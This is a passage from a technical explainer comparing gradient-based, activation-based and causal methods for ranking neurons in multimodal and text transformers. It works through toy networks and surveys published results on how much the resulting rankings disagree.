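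The lists of top neurons suggest that both kinds are present. For one image, 19 of the 20 highest scores come from a single patch, and most of the labels fit a car ("driver", "chassis", "automobile", "vehicles"). But a neuron in layer 9 with the top tokens "lihood", "/**" and "Advertisements" appears in the top 20 for five of the seven images that Schwettmann and colleagues list in their supplement. One of those five images shows a house and another shows a river.

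*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) reports a similar problem in another model, MiniGPT-4. Adding noise to the neurons that this score selected tended to remove the target object from the caption, but it also worsened descriptions of other objects. For example, the caption for a picture of a bear became a long row of capital Rs.

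### Filtering out neurons that matter everywhere

Sato and Takagi's own method also compares each neuron's activation before and after they digitally remove the object from the picture. They keep only neurons whose activation drops by more than a threshold on at least one patch. From these, they keep the ones whose gradient × activation for the object's word exceeds a second threshold. A neuron that supports every caption should fail the first test, because it fires whether or not the object is in the picture.

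Earlier work on text-only models had dealt with the problem. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express a fact in BERT, a small language model that fills in blanks. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron by integrated gradients on the probability of the right answer, using 20 steps from a baseline of zero. Their formula scales one neuron at a time, which would take 6.6 million gradient computations for a fact with nine prompts. They report an average of 13 seconds per fact, so they presumably scale many neurons together.

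Dai and colleagues then refine the ranking by comparing prompts. For each wording of the same fact, they keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the maximum. They count a neuron as a knowledge neuron only if they keep it for a large share of the wordings, initially 70%. Different wordings need the same fact but different grammar, so this step should remove neurons for grammar. They adjust the required share for each relation until an average of two to five neurons per fact remain, so the small number of knowledge neurons is partly a result of their settings.

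The selection is much more specific than one based on activation. Two facts about different relations shared 0.09 knowledge neurons on average, versus 1.92 when Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by raw activation and applied the same refinement. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for the activation-based selection.

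*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2024) extended this approach to Llama-2-7B and to answers longer than one token. Its method, QRNCA, turns each question into a multiple-choice one, so the model only has to produce the letter of the right option. The method shuffles the options and uses three prompt templates so that the result doesn't depend on the letter itself. It sums each neuron's integrated gradients over the templates and divides by the total over all neurons.

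In the gated block $a_k = \sigma(g_k \cdot x)(p_k \cdot x)$, they scale the factor $p_k \cdot x$ and report that this works better than scaling the gate $\sigma(g_k \cdot x)$. By their formula, the choice shouldn't matter, because the activation is the product of the two factors and scaling either one from zero scales the activation in the same way. The difference probably comes from the implementation, for example taking the gradient before $\sigma$ instead of after.

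The next step lowers the scores of neurons that turn up for many questions. If $|C|$ is the number of questions and $n_k$ the number for which neuron $k$ passes the threshold, its score is multiplied by

$$\log\frac{|C|}{n_k + 1}$$

Search engines use almost the same formula to give less weight to common words. Chen and colleagues' set of school subjects has 552 questions, so a neuron that passes for 5 of them gets a factor of 4.5, and one that passes for 137 gets 1.4. They take the 20 highest-scoring neurons and remove any that pass for more than 30% of the questions. The vocabulary projections of these common neurons consist of tokens such as punctuation, "and", and the option letters "B" and "C".

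Many of the remaining neurons are in layers 15 to 18, and switching them off affects the model's answer to the question at hand more than its answers to unrelated questions. But Chen and colleagues found no clear meaning in the vocabulary projections of the middle-layer neurons, so the model may depend on neurons that cannot be labelled by their top words.

### Where slopes mislead

A neuron's slope can be close to zero even when the model depends on that neuron, an effect called saturation. Suppose the attention head in layer 15 already puts almost all its attention on the patches that show the horse. A slightly weaker signal from the layer-12 neuron would hardly change that, but without any signal the head might attend to something else. Integrated gradients reduce this problem because the path to the baseline passes through weaker signals, where the slope is steeper.

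Slopes can also change abruptly. Some models use the activation function ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses zero. Llama-2-7B uses a smooth function, but small differences can still build up over 32 layers. Two nearly identical photos of the same horse may therefore produce noticeably different rankings. Averaging over several images, prompts or points on the path makes the ranking less noisy. With integrated gradients, completeness means the scores should add up to the actual change in output, so if their sum is far from that change, the calculation needs more steps.

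All these scores depend on the target, and a new target needs a new backward pass. It also matters whether the target is the word's score $y_t$, as in Schwettmann and colleagues' work, or its probability $P_t$, as in the methods of Dai and Chen. The slope of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial a_k} = P_t\left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_k} - \sum_v P_v \frac{\partial y_v}{\partial a_k}\right)$$

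where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. A neuron that raises every word equally gets zero here, whereas it would get credit for "horse" if the target were $y_t$. But if the model is almost certain of "horse", the sum is nearly equal to the first term and all the slopes shrink towards zero, which is saturation again. Arora and colleagues avoid this by using the difference between the scores of two candidate words as the target. The ranking then depends on the rival, so neurons that favour "horse" over "bike" need not favour it over "pony".

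The most basic limitation is that a slope is only a prediction of what an intervention would do, not a measurement. The prediction is most accurate for small changes to a single neuron, but researchers usually want to know what happens when they switch off many neurons completely. In the example with two neurons, adding up the gradient × activation scores predicts that "horse" will lose 12 points if we remove both, but it actually loses 6.

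Integrated gradients give the right answer in this example, but they are not guaranteed to do so in general. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. (A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.) So when Arora and colleagues compare gradient methods with others, they test each ranking by replacing the activations of the low-ranked components and rerunning the model.

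## How do causal methods score a neuron?

Instead of predicting an effect from a slope, causal methods change a neuron's activation and measure the result.

### One intervention, step by step

Take the picture of the girl and the horse again, with the caption so far reading "A girl is riding a".

1. Run the model normally and record the score of "horse", say 21.
2. Start a second run on the same picture and prompt. When the computation reaches the neuron, overwrite its activation with a replacement value, for example zero.
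3. Finish the run. The neuron now adds a different vector to the residual stream, and all later attention heads and neurons work with the changed stream.
4. Record the new score of "horse", say 19, and subtract the old one.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of an intervention in this way. For a neuron $k$ with replacement value $a'_k$, it is

$$I_k(x) = y_t\big(x \mid a_k \leftarrow a'_k\big) - y_t(x)$$

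In the example the effect is −2, so the neuron supports "horse". Kramár and colleagues average the effect over many inputs and then drop the sign, which ranks a neuron that suppresses "horse" as high as one that promotes it. Keeping the sign is better when choosing which neurons to label.

The measured effect includes every route from the neuron to the output. Overwriting the layer-12 neuron from the earlier example measures its full effect of 2 points, whether or not the later layers respond linearly. But intervening only at the last position misses what a neuron does on the image patches.

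Replacing an activation with zero or a typical value is called ablation. Replacing it with a value from another input is called activation patching, which needs an additional run to obtain that value. *PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with a text example that uses three runs. The first run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", produces "Paris", and the second, on "The Colosseum is in", produces "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to cause the shift.

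Patching also works in the other direction, and the two directions can produce different results. Suppose "horse" scores 12 on a picture of the girl riding a bike. Copying the layer-12 neuron's activation from the bike run into the horse run lowers "horse" from 21 to 19, which suggests that the model needs the neuron. Copying its activation from the horse run into the bike run raises "horse" only from 12 to 12.1, because the bike picture has no horse patches for the attention head to fetch information from. So the neuron alone is far from enough to produce the word.

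In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two effects, here 1.9, an interaction. It measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. They ranked attention heads in text models by patching in each direction, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was as high as 0.996 when the prompts differed in a single word, but fell as low as 0.10 when they were less similar. For pictures, this is a reason to keep the two scenes as similar as possible and to report the direction of the patch.

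### What to put in the neuron's place

The replacement value determines what the intervention tests.

| Replacement value | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | What would the model do if the neuron added nothing? |
| Mean over a dataset | What would it do if the neuron gave no information about this picture? |
| Value from a random picture | What would it do if the neuron responded to the wrong picture? |
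| Own value plus Gaussian noise | How much does disturbing the neuron disturb the output? |
| Value from a counterfactual picture | Does the neuron's response to the horse, as opposed to the bike, affect the word? |

**Zero** removes the neuron's whole contribution to the residual stream, including any part that is the same for every picture.

Replacing a neuron's activation with **its mean** removes only what varies between pictures, so a neuron with a constant activation scores zero, as it does when the mean is the baseline for integrated gradients. The mean over a set of horse pictures still carries the information that a horse is present, so the set needs to include pictures of other things. The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes, such as 2 for a neuron that is always at either 0 or 20. Using the neuron's activation on a random picture avoids this, but the result depends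 on the picture, so the researcher has to average over several.

**Gaussian noise** is a random number added to the activation, which can leave much of the original information in place. The noise usually has a mean of zero, so it pushes the activation up as often as down. If the output responds linearly, the changes in "horse" will cancel out over many draws, and the researcher has to average their size, ignoring the sign. Noise can also be used to corrupt the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) adds noise to the vectors of important words, with a standard deviation three times that of the word vectors, and compares this with swapping in a different but valid prompt.

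**A counterfactual picture** gives the most specific test. Neurons for the girl, the field or the act of riding should have similar activations in both scenes, so replacing their values with those from the bike picture has little effect. But the test can also miss neurons that the model needs. If a neuron responds equally to everything people ride, its value is the same in the bike picture and the replacement changes nothing, even though the probability of "horse" might fall sharply without that neuron.

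Good counterfactuals are also hard to make. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that counterfactuals for text depend on pairs of prompts that match in all but a few tokens. Images have no equally simple substitution. Erasing the horse leaves a girl sitting in mid-air, and redrawing the scene with a bike changes her posture. Even a clean edit of the horse region can affect the vectors of other patches, because the image encoder's attention layers mix information between patches.

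### When the replacement does the damage

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which an intervention can harm a model. "Deletion" removes information that the model was using. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, which can make the model respond as if it had received a different input or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Only harm from deletion shows that the original activation was useful.

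For example, if a neuron's activation is always 5, setting it to zero could disrupt attention in later layers and lower the score of "horse", along with the scores of "bus" and "apple" on other pictures. Measuring the effect on these unrelated words would show that the neuron isn't specific to horses.

Li and Janson estimate how much spoofing matters by searching for the constant replacement value that damages the model least on average. They argue that any extra damage from using zero, the mean or a random value must come from spoofing, since the best constant also removes all information about the input. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a text model, by replacing the outputs of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. A single neuron contributes much less to the residual stream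 than a whole block, so spoofing is probably a smaller problem when researchers switch off one neuron. It becomes more serious when they switch off thousands at once.

Natural values don't fully solve the problem, because they can form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always lie within 5 of the origin. One input gives (5, 0) and another gives (0, 5). Copying the first neuron's value into the second input gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the origin. Both values are normal, but the model never produces them together. Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual neurons will eventually produce such a combination unless the natural range is a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

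Such combinations are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if they activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, especially if that pathway produces the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether researchers could detect this by planting hidden pathways in four text models. The pathways were inactive on all normal test prompts, so switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them.

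Liu and Chen found that the distance between a patched activation and normal ones is an unreliable check. Two common distance measures did worse than chance on one of their tasks in all four models, so interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal by these measures. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, flags activations that exceed a set distance. The measure it uses was fairly good in some settings and worse than chance in others. A better check was to rerun the intervention while keeping later neurons within their normal ranges and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons in the pathway left their normal range, but less reliably when only their combination was unusual.

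In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in this way. In Qwen2.5-7B, one method searched for a direction to patch, with the most obvious directions excluded, and about 30% of its successes on one task were suspicious. All these interventions changed the residual stream rather than individual neurons, so the rates may not apply to neuron selection. Still, they suggest that hidden pathways are a greater concern for interventions that researchers have optimised to succeed.

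### Neurons that cover for each other

Causal methods can miss an important neuron even when they use a realistic replacement value. If two neurons do the same job, or if one takes over when the other is missing, removing either changes little. A ranking based on single interventions therefore places both near the bottom.

In a well-known example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Some attention heads move the right name to the output, and others act as backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the backup heads score low in tests of one head at a time but take over when researchers remove the main ones.

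Patching several neurons together can reveal this. Let $E$ be the drop in "horse" after an intervention. For two neurons A and B,

$$E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A, B)$$

where $X$ is their interaction. If each neuron fully covers for the other, $E(A)$ and $E(B)$ are zero and the interaction accounts for the whole drop. The interaction can also be negative. In the earlier example of an attention head that multiplies two activations, removing either neuron costs 6 points and removing both also costs 6, so $X$ is −6.

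Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this equation, with an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A group of 20 has more than a million such terms, so adding up the components' individual scores may give a poor estimate of the group's effect. Replacing the outputs of more components can even do less damage. In their experiment on GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by less than replacing those of only the 26 heads known to perform the task.

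Nobody can test every possible group of neurons, so researchers have to choose some. They can patch the top neurons from a ranking that takes less compute, or draw groups at random. Kramár and colleagues rank components with a gradient-based estimate, patch the highest-ranked ones individually, and then patch random subsets of the rest to check whether the estimate missed any large effects.

Patching a group of neurons gives a score that doesn't show which members mattered. If removing 100 neurons lowers "horse" by 6 points, one neuron may account for all 6, or each may account for 0.06. Splitting the group in half and testing again can help locate a single important neuron. But if two neurons can each compensate for the other's removal and end up in different halves, removing either half will appear to have no effect.

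### A causal baseline that cannot rank

This problem affects the causal method that Fang and colleagues used as a baseline, which picked a "vehicles" neuron for "horse". The method adds Gaussian noise to activations and measures the change in the target output. The noise has zero mean and the same variance as the activations in the neuron's layer. To save time, Fang and colleagues disturb several neurons at once and divide the change evenly among them.

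Take an invented group of three neurons. For simplicity, assume their effects add up and ignore the randomness of the noise:

| Neuron | Change in "horse" if disturbed alone | Score after even division |
|---|---|---|
| "horses" | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| punctuation | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| "vehicles" | 0 | 1.0 |

The group changes "horse" by 3 points, so each of its three neurons gets a score of 1. The "vehicles" neuron ties with the "horses" neuron despite having no effect. Comparisons between groups can also be wrong. If a second group has three neurons that each change "horse" by 1.3, all three outrank the "horses" neuron, although each has less than half its effect. If the "vehicles" neuron changed "horse" by −3 instead of 0, the first group's total would be zero, and so would all three of its scores.

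Redrawing the groups at random would help identify neurons with large effects. Such a neuron raises the score of every group it joins, so its average score would gradually rise above the others. Fang and colleagues don't report the size of the groups or whether they redrew them, but they name a single best neuron for each picture. With one fixed grouping, that neuron would tie with the rest of its group, so they either redrew the groups or broke the tie another way.

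Even with redrawing, the differences between neurons' scores shrink as the groups get larger, because a neuron's own effect makes up only a fraction of its score. The rest comes from the other neurons in the group and from the random noise. In groups of 1,000, the difference of 2.4 points between the "horses" neuron and the punctuation neuron becomes 0.0024, so detecting it would take very many redraws.

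The noise also creates a distortion because all neurons in a layer get noise with the same variance. A neuron that normally stays between 0 and 0.1 may jump to 3, while one that ranges from 0 to 20 hardly leaves its usual values. The baseline could therefore favour neurons with normally low activations because the noise pushes them far outside their usual range.

Fang and colleagues take a similar shortcut for integrated gradients, scaling many neurons together. This does less harm there because backpropagation still gives each neuron its own gradient. The causal baseline produces only one number for the whole group, so its poor semantic match in their experiments is weak evidence against causal selection in general. Wang and colleagues also include a group-patching baseline, again without describing the groups, and the neurons it selects affect the model far more than random ones do.

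### HONES: disrupting heads to rank neurons

HONES (Head-Oriented Neuron Explanation & Steering), a method from Wang and colleagues, intervenes on attention heads, which are far fewer than neurons, instead of on neurons one at a time. It ranks neurons by how their direct contributions change in response to these interventions. The method has two stages and uses no gradients.

**Finding the heads.** For each head $h$, HONES replaces the output $o^{(h)}$ with the average output of the other heads in the same layer:

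$$\tilde o^{(h)}(x) = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h' \neq h} o^{(h')}(x)$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. The head's importance $S(h)$ is the average drop in task performance, for example in accuracy on questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues keep the 30 most important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 25 most important in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They chose these numbers by removing between 5 and 50 top heads and finding the point where removing more made little difference.

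**Scoring the neurons.** HONES runs the model normally and computes every neuron's direct contribution $c_k(x,y)$ to the right answer $y$, using the combined target vector and the last prompt position as described earlier. It then replaces one important head at a time, reruns the model and computes the contributions again. If a neuron's contribution falls, it gets credit for the drop. If it rises, it gets zero. The final score averages these drops over the dataset $D$ and weights each head by its importance:

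$$I_k = \sum_h \frac{S(h)}{\sum_{h'} S(h')} \cdot \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \max\!\big(0,\; c_k(x,y) - c_k^{(h)}(x,y)\big)$$

Both outer sums run over the selected heads, and $c_k^{(h)}$ is the contribution with head $h$ replaced. HONES ranks all neurons by $I_k$ and keeps the top 1%.

Suppose a neuron contributes 0.6 to the answer on a single example, and there are two important heads with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Replacing the first head lowers the contribution to 0.2, and replacing the second lowers it to 0.5. The neuron's score is

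$$0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

HONES gives a score of zero to a neuron that contributes 0.9 regardless of what the important heads do, although that neuron would rank higher by direct contribution alone. This filters out neurons that promote the answer without using information from those heads.

Replacing a head's output with the average across the heads in its layer is a compromise. Wang and colleagues say that this causes fewer unnatural states than replacing it with zero would, and a variant that used Gaussian noise selected neurons that mattered much less to the model. But the average comes from the same picture, so it can still contain information about the horse if other heads in the layer attend to it. Different heads also do different jobs, so their average isn't necessarily a normal output for the head it replaces.

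The order of the layers imposes a stricter limit, because replacing a head changes only what the model computes afterwards. A neuron can therefore get credit only from heads in its own layer or earlier ones. When HONES replaces the head in layer 15, the layer-12 neuron that supplies information to that head gets no credit. Wang and colleagues describe the method as tracing back to neurons that provide information along important pathways, but the formula gives credit to neurons that receive information from the heads and pass it on to the output. Like the direct contribution score, it also omits a neuron's effects through later layers.

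Counting only the drops also favours neurons with erratic contributions. If replacing a head lowers a neuron's contribution by 0.4 on half the examples and raises it by 0.4 on the other half, the average change is zero, but the neuron gets a score of 0.2 from that head. Averaging first and then discarding negative results would avoid this, but it would miss neurons that help on some inputs and hurt on others.

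HONES selects neurons without altering them. The interventions show how a neuron depends on the heads, and the output weights show which words the neuron promotes, but neither shows that the model's answer depends on the neuron. Wang and colleagues test for that dependence separately by switching off the selected neurons on pictures they didn't use for the ranking.

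## Why do the families pick different neurons?

The families can pick different neurons for the same picture, even when every score is exact, because their scores measure different things. The differences are easy to see in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### Six scores on one small network

In this invented network, six early neurons, A to F, determine the score $y$ of the word "horse":

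$$y = 0A + 1.5B + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3C-1) + 4D + 4(E+F) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(E+F-1)$$

The two ReLU terms are neurons in a later layer, $G = \mathrm{ReLU}(3C-1)$ and $H = \mathrm{ReLU}(E+F-1)$. The numbers in front of A, B, D, E and F are their vocabulary projections on "horse". Neuron C has a projection of zero and affects the word only by activating G.

For one picture, the activations are $A=10$, $B=2$, $C=1$, $D=0$ and $E=F=1$. That makes $G=2$ and $H=1$, so

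$$y = 0 + 3 + 4 + 0 + 8 - 4 = 11$$

| Neuron | Activation | Direct contribution | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Single ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last column gives the drop in $y$ when we set one neuron to zero and recompute G and H. For integrated gradients, all six activations rise together from zero to their actual values. G stays at zero until C reaches 1/3, so the slope for C is 0 for the first third of the path and 6 for the rest, which averages 4. The slope for E is 4 until $E+F$ reaches 1, halfway along. After that, H cancels whatever E adds, so the slope is 0 and the average over the whole path is 2.

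If a researcher has time to label only two neurons, raw activation would select A and B, direct contribution would select E and F, and the plain gradient would select C and D. These pairs don't overlap. The other three scores would all select B and C.

Neuron A has five times the activation of any other neuron but no influence on "horse". In a real model, such a neuron might affect other words, or later layers might not use its output.

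**Indirect effect.** C's direct contribution is zero because it affects the word through G, which has a direct contribution of 4. If the ranking includes later neurons, G ties with E and F at the top. The direct contribution score therefore finds the last neuron on the route from C to the word, but not C. This can help with labelling, because G's output weights point towards "horse" and C's do not. Gradient × activation finds C but gives it 6 instead of 4, because it assumes that the slope stays at 6 as C's activation falls to zero.

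Turning D up would raise the score of "horse", which makes D useful for steering the model. But D's activation is zero on this picture, so D can't explain why the score is 11. That conclusion assumes a baseline of zero. If D's mean activation is 1, mean ablation replaces the zero with 1 and raises $y$ from 11 to 15. D's effect is then as large as C's, in the opposite direction.

**Saturation and redundancy.** Either E or F alone adds 4 to "horse", and both together also add 4, because H cancels the rest. Both slopes are therefore zero, and removing either neuron leaves $y$ unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 4. Direct contribution leaves out H and gives the pair a score of 8. Integrated gradients give each neuron a score of 2, which adds up to the right total of 4 but doesn't match the effect of removing either neuron alone. On another picture, where F is inactive, removing E would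 lower $y$ by 4.

The cut-off matters here too. Removing the top two neurons by integrated gradients, B and C, lowers $y$ to 4. Removing E as well changes nothing, but then removing F lowers $y$ to zero. Ranking by single ablation doesn't determine which neuron comes after B and C, because A, D, E and F tie at zero.

Testing all 64 combinations of the six neurons would resolve this, but a real model has far too many neurons to test every combination. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) lists several alternatives, including clustering neurons with correlated activations before ablating them. Clustering would group E and F together if they usually fire on the same pictures. It would probably miss a backup neuron that becomes active only when the main one fails, since the two would rarely fire together.

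### How the scores are related

The scores in the table are closely related mathematically. Take a neuron in layer $l$, at the last position, with output weights $w_k$. What it adds to the residual stream reaches the end of the network in two ways. The residual stream carries the vector itself forward unchanged, and later blocks respond to it by adding vectors of their own. For a small change in $h^l$, the change in the last hidden state is therefore

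$$\frac{\partial h^L}{\partial h^l} = I + J^l$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the unchanged vector, and $J^l$ for the response of all later blocks. Multiplying by the neuron's activation, its output weights and the unembedding row of the target word gives

$$\underbrace{a_k\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_k}}_{\text{gradient × activation}} = \underbrace{a_k\,(u_t\cdot w_k)}_{\text{direct contribution}} + \underbrace{a_k\,(u_t\cdot J^l w_k)}_{\text{through later layers}}$$

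The direct contribution score is therefore the direct-path part of gradient × activation. In the small network, C has a direct part of 0 and an indirect part of 6. E has a direct part of 4 and an indirect part of −4, so the direct contribution score ranks it first, while gradient × activation, which adds the two parts, gives it zero.

The equation ignores the final normalisation. If we include it, the direct part also contains that step's learned factors and a correction for the change in the vector's overall size.

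The link to ablation comes from a Taylor expansion. If the output is a smooth function of the neuron's activation, setting the activation to zero lowers the output by

$$y_t(a_k) - y_t(0) = a_k\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_k} - \frac{a_k^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 y_t}{\partial a_k^2} + \dots$$

with all derivatives taken at the actual activation. Gradient × activation is the first term, so it is a first-order estimate of zero ablation. The remaining terms measure how the slope changes on the way to zero. ReLU has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist, but the error has the same cause: C's slope drops from 6 to 0 along the way, and the estimate is 2 points too high.

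Direct contribution omits the response of later layers, gradient × activation includes it but treats it as linear, and single ablation measures it exactly. None of the three accounts for interactions between neurons removed together.

All three scores agree for neurons in the last layer at the last position, apart from the final normalisation. They should therefore differ mostly for earlier neurons.

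Gradient × activation multiplies raw activation by the plain gradient. Either one can be large while the other is zero, as A and D show. The activation and gradient rankings differ further because activation has arbitrary units, and any rescaling that moves a neuron up one ranking moves it down the other.

The integrated gradients scores of all the neurons add up to the effect of ablating them together, but researchers usually ablate only some of them. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) tested such partial ablations in a network with convolutional layers. In each layer, it reset the 10% of neurons furthest from their baseline values and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The average error in the first convolutional layer was 457.9 with 10 integration steps and 458.5 with 100. In the second, it was 255.5 and 255.7. More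 steps didn't reduce the error, so numerical error wasn't the cause. The likely cause is interaction with the other 90% of neurons, which change along the integration path but aren't reset in the ablation.

### The same picture, different neurons

Fang and colleagues list the top neuron from each family for several pictures in GILL, the model that produces both text and images. The table gives the first two words of each neuron's label for their three main examples. "Word" means the neuron chosen for the caption, and "picture" means the one chosen for the generated image.

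| Concept | Gradient | Raw activation | Causal | Their own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, word | L28.U4786: dog, shark | L30.U13868: animals, animal | L27.U14262: vehicles, trucks | L23.U5318: horses, horse |
| Horse, picture | L29.U14374: farming, farm | L26.U12957: animal, animals | L28.U1208: Kinnikuman, cffff | L23.U5318: horses, horse |
| Dog, word | L28.U12056: child, Child | L24.U12845: dogs, dog | L25.U3655: those, Those | L24.U10710: dogs, Dog |
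| Dog, picture | L26.U1135: adopt, pet | L30.U13868: animals, animal | L31.U1135: weeds, chickens | L24.U12845: dogs, dog |
| Ship, word | L26.U3972: diving, digging | L28.U11438: boat, car | L30.U3335: inar, set | L30.U2503: ship, ships |
| Ship, picture | L27.U8984: bush, tree | L25.U2539: swim, swimming | L25.U5113: bronze, sign | L28.U10626: ship, ships |

The gradient column probably shows gradient × activation. Fang and colleagues label it only "Grad", but they say they present the best baseline from each family, and gradient × activation has the best average label scores of their gradient methods.

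No two of the four methods choose the same neuron in any of the six rows, or in the six rows for three further pictures in the paper's appendix.

Raw activation picks the generic "animals" neuron L30.U13868 for both the word "horse" and the picture of the dog. We would expect this from a score that doesn't depend on the target, because a neuron that responds to animals in general can fire more strongly on a horse than any neuron specific to horses. But for the word "dog", raw activation picks the more specific "dogs" neuron L24.U12845, which Fang and colleagues' own score picks for the dog's picture.

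Oddly, the causal and gradient methods both pick L28.U1208, whose top tokens include "Kinnikuman" and "Nanto", but for different generated images. The causal method picks it for the horse, and the gradient method picks it for an image where Fang and colleagues' score picks a "bike" neuron. The neuron may affect many generated images regardless of what they show. Or it may work like C, through later layers, in which case its vocabulary projection isn't a useful guide to its role. Chance can't be ruled out either, because the causal baseline divides a group's effect evenly among its neurons.

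These examples are weak evidence of how much the rankings differ overall. Two methods could share 90 of their top 100 neurons and still rank different neurons first. Fang and colleagues also chose the examples to show the advantages of their own score. They leave the direct contribution score out of the table, arguing that it is the same quantity they use to make the labels. The two are not quite the same, because the score also multiplies the vocabulary projection by the activation. Its top neurons would have been the most useful comparison with gradient × activation.

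### How much do the rankings overlap?

To measure disagreement properly, we would compare longer lists, such as the top 1% by each score. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each list would contain about 3,520 neurons, and two random lists of that length would share about 35. No published study appears to report this overlap between families for a multimodal model. Fang and colleagues report overlap percentages, but only between repeated runs of the same method.

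The closest figures come from text-only models. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings as part of an audit that switches selected units off. It ranked rows of weight matrices, including those in the attention blocks, so the figures don't transfer directly to neurons as defined here. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, rankings based on activation or weight size had rank correlations of −0.30 to −0.58 with rankings based on integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. On Qwen3-8B, they ranged from −0.43 to 0.04.

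A negative correlation means that units ranked high by one method tend to rank low by the other. This is more disagreement than one might expect from noise in two measures of the same thing. But a correlation over more than a million rows mostly reflects rows that nobody would label, and the top 1% could behave differently.

Methods within a family can also disagree. Eswar and colleagues measured the overlap between integrated gradients and relevance propagation with the Jaccard index, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For a list of length $n$ and $x$ shared units, this is

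$$\frac{x}{2n-x}$$

Eswar and colleagues looked for the 1% of rows that most push the model to comply with harmful requests, so that switching them off makes it refuse. The index was only 3% to 6%. They read this as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, but solving for $x$ gives about 6 to 11. Random lists would share one. With general language modelling as the target and 30% of the rows selected, the gradient-side methods had an average index of about 0.63 to 0.68, so they shared around four-fifths of each list. Some of that agreement is built in, because one of the methods combines the other two. Still, high overlap on long lists doesn't guarantee high overlap on the short ones that researchers label.

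Arora and colleagues found a similar split among methods that rank whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in text models. Rankings from activation patching resembled those from the stronger gradient methods, such as expected gradients, which evaluate the slope at random points between two inputs. Rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from these, mainly for feed-forward blocks and hardly at all for attention heads. So a causal method and a gradient method can agree more closely than two gradient methods do. If the pattern also holds within blocks, the choice of method matters most for feed-forward neurons.

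*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) separates the influence of the two factors in gradient × activation. The study looks for groups of neurons in text models, starting from the five highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. Within the first 10,000 groups, the product of gradient size and activation size gave the highest coverage after causal tests, at 9.94%. All the scores that used a gradient did substantially better than the three that used only activations, so leaving out the gradient lowers coverage more than leaving out the activation. The choice of score therefore affects which groups a researcher finds, as well as which individual neurons are selected.

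### Early layers and late layers

The decomposition into direct and indirect parts suggests that direct contribution should favour later layers, where neurons influence the word mostly through the residual stream. Gradient × activation can also give high scores to earlier neurons that act through later blocks. Sato and Takagi found this pattern in the multimodal model MiniGPT-4 when they used 90 pictures and selected the same number of neurons with each method. Gradient × activation, as Schwettmann and colleagues use it, selected neurons mostly in earlier layers, while Pan and colleagues' direct contribution score selected neurons heavily concentrated in the final layer. Sato and Takagi's own two-stage method favoured the middle to later layers.

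But their set-up partly guarantees this difference. For the two older methods, they averaged each neuron's scores over the image positions, whereas Pan and colleagues use the last position. A neuron's output at an image position can affect the caption only if a later attention block carries it to the position that predicts the next word. The residual stream doesn't move information between positions, so the identity matrix drops out of the equation above:

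$$\frac{\partial h^L_{\text{last}}}{\partial h^l_{\text{image}}} = J^l_{\text{image}\to\text{last}}$$

No attention block follows the feed-forward block of the final layer, so final-layer neurons at image positions can't affect the caption, and neither can noise added to them there. Their gradient at those positions is exactly zero, so gradient × activation can never select them there. The direct contribution formula can still give them high scores, because it multiplies activations by vocabulary projections without accounting for position.

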